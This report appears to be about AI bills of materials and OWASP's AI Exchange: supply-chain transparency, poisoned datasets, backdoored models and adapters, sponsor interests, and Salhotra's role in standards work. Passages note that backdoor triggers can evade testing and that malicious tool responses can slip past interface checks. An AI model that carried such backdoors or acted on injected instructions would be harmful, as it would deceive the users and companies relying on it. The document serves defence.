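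Lists made during training are harder to fake, particularly if special hardware verifies the process. Erfan and colleagues mention several such systems, including AICert, which ties a model to a hash of its training data. A customer could then verify that the supplier had used a particular dataset, but somebody would still have to check the dataset for poisoned data.

Contracts can give suppliers a reason to be truthful. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials* (2026), a law firm's article for manufacturers, frames the issue as whether the buyer can identify and verify an AI system's parts and preserve evidence of its history. A contract could, for example, require the supplier to give notice before changing its model and to compensate the buyer if the list proves false. The insurer could demand such terms from a software vendor, but not from the stranger who uploaded adapter B for free. Many of the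 risks come from free components of that kind.

Signatures and contracts offer little protection against a backdoor in a correctly listed model, so the insurer has to test the model itself. SC Media describes OWASP's advice to scan adapters for anomalies and to attack models to see how they respond. Repeated tests can also show whether a model's answers have changed since the last version. But a careful attacker will choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, so a clean result lowers the risk without removing it. The AIBOM helps by showing which models the company needs to test and which products to withdraw if one fails.

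### Flaws without a shared catalogue

Security tools can match an SBOM against CVE, a public catalogue of flaws in ordinary software. Models have no equally comprehensive catalogue. A company could therefore have a perfect AIBOM but no reliable catalogue to compare it with.

Protect AI's database, which supplied the flagged models for Nguyen and colleagues, is a partial substitute. By April 2025 it had logged four million scans covering 1.4 million model repositories, and Hugging Face displays its warnings. But one company decides what goes into it, and scanning files detects dangerous code better than bad behaviour. A model that gives subtly wrong medical advice may have a clean file. The meaning of "flaw" is also unsettled, and members of the CISA community group disagreed about whether a model's odd behaviour belonged on the list.

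Copies make matching harder still. Developers often publish compressed versions of well-known models, and compression changes a model's hash even if the copy keeps the original's faults. Many of the best-documented models in the study by Erfan and colleagues were redistributed or compressed versions of families such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. A warning about the original would reach users of a copy only if the copy's AIBOM listed the original. Lineage is therefore worth recording now, before a shared catalogue exists, because a company may struggle to reconstruct it later.

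## OWASP's AI security standards and Salhotra's part in them

The AIBOM project chose to work with the OWASP AI Exchange, which Salhotra also co-leads, to help organisations adopt AIBOMs. The Exchange is a free online guide to attacks on AI systems and the safeguards, or controls, against them. Rob van der Veer, chief AI officer at the Dutch consultancy Software Improvement Group, started it in October 2022 and still leads it. By its own count, the guide is now 383 pages long. It groups attacks into those made through a model's inputs, those made during development, and those on the ordinary computer systems around a model in use.

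### How the text reaches formal standards

Anyone can propose a change to the guide on GitHub, but the project screens people before they join its group of more than 170 authors. The authors have given up copyright, so a standards committee can copy a passage without permission. The Exchange submits text through an official liaison arrangement for outside groups, and the committee decides what to keep.

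According to the OWASP AI Exchange's *0. AI Security Overview*, the project has contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and another 70 to prEN 18282, a draft European security standard for the EU's AI Act. The European standard could have more legal force, because once the EU formally recognises a standard under the Act, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

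The project reported these page counts itself, and they measure what it submitted rather than what the committees kept. The European work has also taken longer than van der Veer hoped. In February 2025, he told OWASP's board in *OWASP's role in standardization* (van der Veer, 2025) that the working group had approved the AI Act standard and that the European Commission and EU countries were consulting on it. He proposed a press release for the following month, arguing that practitioners keep standards from being "made in an ivory tower". The Exchange still calls the standard a draft and says 17 of its contributors reviewed it in summer 2026.

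EU member states elected van der Veer co-editor of that standard, which helps explain how a volunteer project gained so much access. Because some of the same people worked on both the guide and the standard, agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. The Exchange is now adding research it did for the standard to the guide. The project is also inconsistent about its ambitions. Its *AI Exchange Charter* promises "NOT to set a standard, but to drive standards", yet its overview describes the guide as informally becoming "the standard in AI security".

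The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Annex IV of the AI Act requires technical documentation of a system's software components, training datasets and data provenance. The Act does not require an AIBOM, but a company that keeps a good one would already have much of that information.

### Salhotra's duties and statements

OWASP AI Exchange lists Salhotra as a contributor from Zenjin AI and credits him with collaboration, sponsorship, management, agentic AI (systems that can take actions as well as answer questions) and a step-by-step guide to help organisations set up AI security. According to the project's roadmap, he leads promotion, fundraising and the guide, and he and van der Veer share the work of aligning standards. Chris Cochran leads the current agentic AI work.

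Most of these duties involve organising people and finding money. Salhotra may have influenced standards through partnerships and events without drafting the text, but he is not among the 17 people credited with reviewing the AI Act standard.

Salhotra has said little about standards in print. In 2024 he was the only listed speaker for a session at OWASP's AI summit during the RSAC security conference. The OWASP GenAI Security Project describes the session's subject as the effect of OWASP's top ten list of language-model risks "through working with standards", but its short summary contains no argument. There is no known statement by him on standards from 2025. In the abstract for the Vienna session in June 2026, OWASP calls the guide the closest publicly available alignment of expert consensus. Salhotra shares that abstract with van der Veer and Behnaz Karimi, who leads the Exchange's work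 on testing, so the claim may not be his.

### What the Exchange recommends for the AI supply chain

A group wrote the supply-chain advice in OWASP AI Exchange's *3. Development-time threats*. The contributor list credits Alon Tron with improving that advice and S M Zia Ur Rashid with a project on supply-chain requirements. Salhotra's entry does not mention the advice.

The Exchange's account of the supply chain covers data, models, model hosting and "abilities", as well as the software that companies already get from suppliers. An ability is something an AI agent can use while it works. It may be a connection to an outside tool, often through an MCP server, or a "skill", a description of how to do a task. The supplier may also be another department of the same company.

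The Exchange recommends a bill of materials for each agent that lists its MCP servers, skills, plug-ins, libraries and configuration files as well as its model versions. The company should reject an agent that doesn't match the approved list, and keep checking for changes after release. Suppose a travel-booking agent relies on an outside supplier's payment tool. If someone replaces that tool, the company can detect the change by comparing the running agent with its list. But if the supplier changes how the tool works on its own servers, the agent may still match the list. The Exchange therefore also recommends rejecting tool responses that no longer fit the agreed interface, although a malicious response in the right format could still get through.

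According to the Exchange, a useful AIBOM shows who made each claim and how, what the list covers and how complete it is. Claims should come with evidence that a customer can check, such as a hash or a test result. The list should also be updated when the company adds a dataset, releases a major version or changes a critical dependency. A statement of completeness would be particularly valuable because many public AIBOMs omit the training data.

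For models from less trusted sources, the Exchange suggests inspecting the file and listing the model's layers without loading it, then running it in isolation while watching for suspicious network activity. It also advises companies to ask suppliers how they test their products and report incidents. Each company decides how much of this its risks justify. A small company would struggle to do all of it, so the step-by-step guide could be useful if Salhotra's team ranks the tasks by importance.

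The Exchange is more careful than the AIBOM project about what AIBOMs can do. It warns that an AIBOM "is not a control in itself" and that false or incomplete records can undermine the whole process.

Its references include an "OWASP AIBOM Foundations Guide v1.0". This may be the practical guide that Salhotra's project planned, under a different title, but the reference does not list which OWASP group wrote it. The reference is the best sign so far that the project may have finished a guide.

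### How the AIBOM work is divided

Salhotra's project uses the CycloneDX format, which has been able to describe machine-learning models since version 1.5. The CycloneDX guide explains how to record each field, including prompt templates and links to the AI Act's requirements. The standards body Ecma has adopted the format as ECMA-424.

The Linux Foundation's SPDX is also a formal standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021. Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues extended it to cover AI, as they describe in *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). The foundation has published a report on making AIBOMs with SPDX 3.0, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The foundation's OpenChain Project is drafting a guide to managing AIBOMs, so that companies exchanging AI products can judge whether a supplier's process is sound.

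The AIBOM Generator has a separate history. Helen Oakley and Dmitry Raidman, two of the leaders of the community group that worked on SBOMs for AI at CISA, developed it and first showed it at RSAC's 2025 conference. They contributed it to OWASP in December 2025, according to ThreatCluster's *AIBOM Generator Contributed to OWASP for AI Supply Chain Transparency*, a summary on a news aggregator. OWASP said in its announcement that users wanted the tool to develop under open, shared governance. The tool is now part of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which publishes guidance on generative AI. The project's *OWASP AIBOM Generator* describes a tool for models hosted on Hugging Face, so a company could not use it on a closed model.

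| Effort | Home | Main product |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM project | OWASP | Guidance on using AIBOMs, with tools planned |
| AI Exchange | OWASP | A guide to AI threats and controls, including supplier checks |
| CycloneDX | OWASP and Ecma | A file format and a guide to its fields |
| AIBOM Generator | OWASP GenAI Security Project | A tool that writes and scores AIBOMs, with a handbook planned |
| SPDX | Linux Foundation | A second file format and a report on using it for AI |
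| OpenChain | Linux Foundation | A draft guide to managing AIBOMs within a company |

Some of this is a sensible division of labour, since a company may need a format, a tool that fills it in and advice on what to do with the result. The projects overlap most in their guides. The Generator's team is writing a handbook on using AIBOMs for governance, compliance and incident response, which is close to what Salhotra's project planned. Both groups also planned open-source tools.

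The names make the overlap more confusing, since a newcomer could easily mistake the GenAI group's "OWASP AIBOM Initiative" for the OWASP AIBOM Project. Salhotra has connections to both sides, as OWASP lists a leadership role for him in the top ten for language models, which the GenAI Security Project publishes. But neither AIBOM group names the other as a partner in its announcement. Salhotra's project launched before the Generator joined OWASP, which may explain the omission from its announcement.

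### Whether several efforts help

Working in parallel let Oakley and Raidman release a working tool before anyone had settled the standards, and learn from what users found missing. Having separate groups also meant the work didn't depend on any one host, so when publication of the community group's AI paper stalled at CISA, its members could continue at OWASP.

The lack of an agreed minimum for AIBOMs mainly affects companies that exchange them. In their memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson warn that without one, some companies will invest too little in AIBOMs and others will collect data that does little to reduce risk. Customers won't know what to request, and toolmakers won't know what to build. A bank might receive one list in CycloneDX and another in SPDX. Software can convert a model's name or version between the formats. But if one supplier identifies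 its training datasets and the other writes only "public web data", the bank can't search both lists for a poisoned dataset, even after conversion.

Having two formats is therefore a smaller problem than disagreement about what to put in them. Merging SPDX and CycloneDX would take years and would not settle which facts a supplier must disclose. Within OWASP, though, there is little reason for several volunteer groups to write similar guides. A joint guide would also save readers from working out which advice is current.

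Van der Veer has also tried to reduce duplication across AI security more broadly. In April 2026 the Exchange convened a forum in Arlington, Virginia, where OWASP, the US standards agency NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and four other organisations formed a coordinating group called MOSAIC. SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) quotes him saying that "our job here is not to build another framework". The members plan to agree on definitions of safety, security and risk, and to share their roadmaps. The announcement mentions neither AIBOM fields nor the Linux Foundation, so MOSAIC may do little for the bank with two incompatible lists. SANS credits Shoshana Cox of the Exchange with the idea for the meeting and does not mention Salhotra, although collaboration is one of his duties.

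### Sponsors and business interests

Salhotra is the sponsorship contact for both the AI Exchange and the AIBOM project. The AI Exchange's sponsorship page lists one gold sponsor, "Straker", which appears to be a misspelling of the AI security company Straiker. The silver sponsors are Casco, which tests AI applications, and AI Security Academy, a training company. The AIBOM project's silver sponsor, Prediction Guard, sells a product that exports AIBOMs in CycloneDX format, according to Bowen's announcement of the deal.

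All these companies could gain customers if organisations take AI security more seriously, and some of their employees work on the guidance. The Exchange credits Venkata Sai Kishore Modalavalasa of Straiker with extensive editing and reviewing the AI Act standard. It credits Aishwarya Ramasethu of Prediction Guard with material on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

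In his SC Media biography, Salhotra says he advises "many security and AI companies", invests in start-ups and is a limited partner in several venture capital firms that specialise in cybersecurity. A limited partner puts money into a fund but usually does not choose its investments. He names none of the companies or funds, so readers cannot tell whether any of them sponsors his projects or sells AIBOM tools.

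The Exchange has rules against promotion. Contributors should focus on open-source tools and should not promote commercial tools, companies or individuals. When proposing a change, they should disclose any affiliation with a tool or article they cite. These rules would stop Straiker from advertising itself in the guide, but they apply to contributed text and do not cover a project leader's investments. OWASP's wider policies may set further limits.

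None of this shows that sponsors have distorted the guidance. The supply-chain advice recommends CycloneDX, which is free, and names no commercial product. The guidance also warns that an AIBOM is not a control in itself, which a sponsor trying to sell AIBOM software would be unlikely to want. A volunteer project that excluded experts who work for security companies would lose much of its expertise on the attacks.

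The greater risk is in what the projects recommend. Prediction Guard can benefit from advice to adopt AIBOMs even if nobody mentions its product, and a rule against advertising can't prevent that. The Exchange also offers sponsors the chance to "participate in the development of global AI security guidelines, standards, and regulations". Since anyone can contribute for free, it is unclear what extra access sponsors get. The Exchange could explain this on its sponsorship page, and Salhotra could list the companies he advises or invests in publicly.
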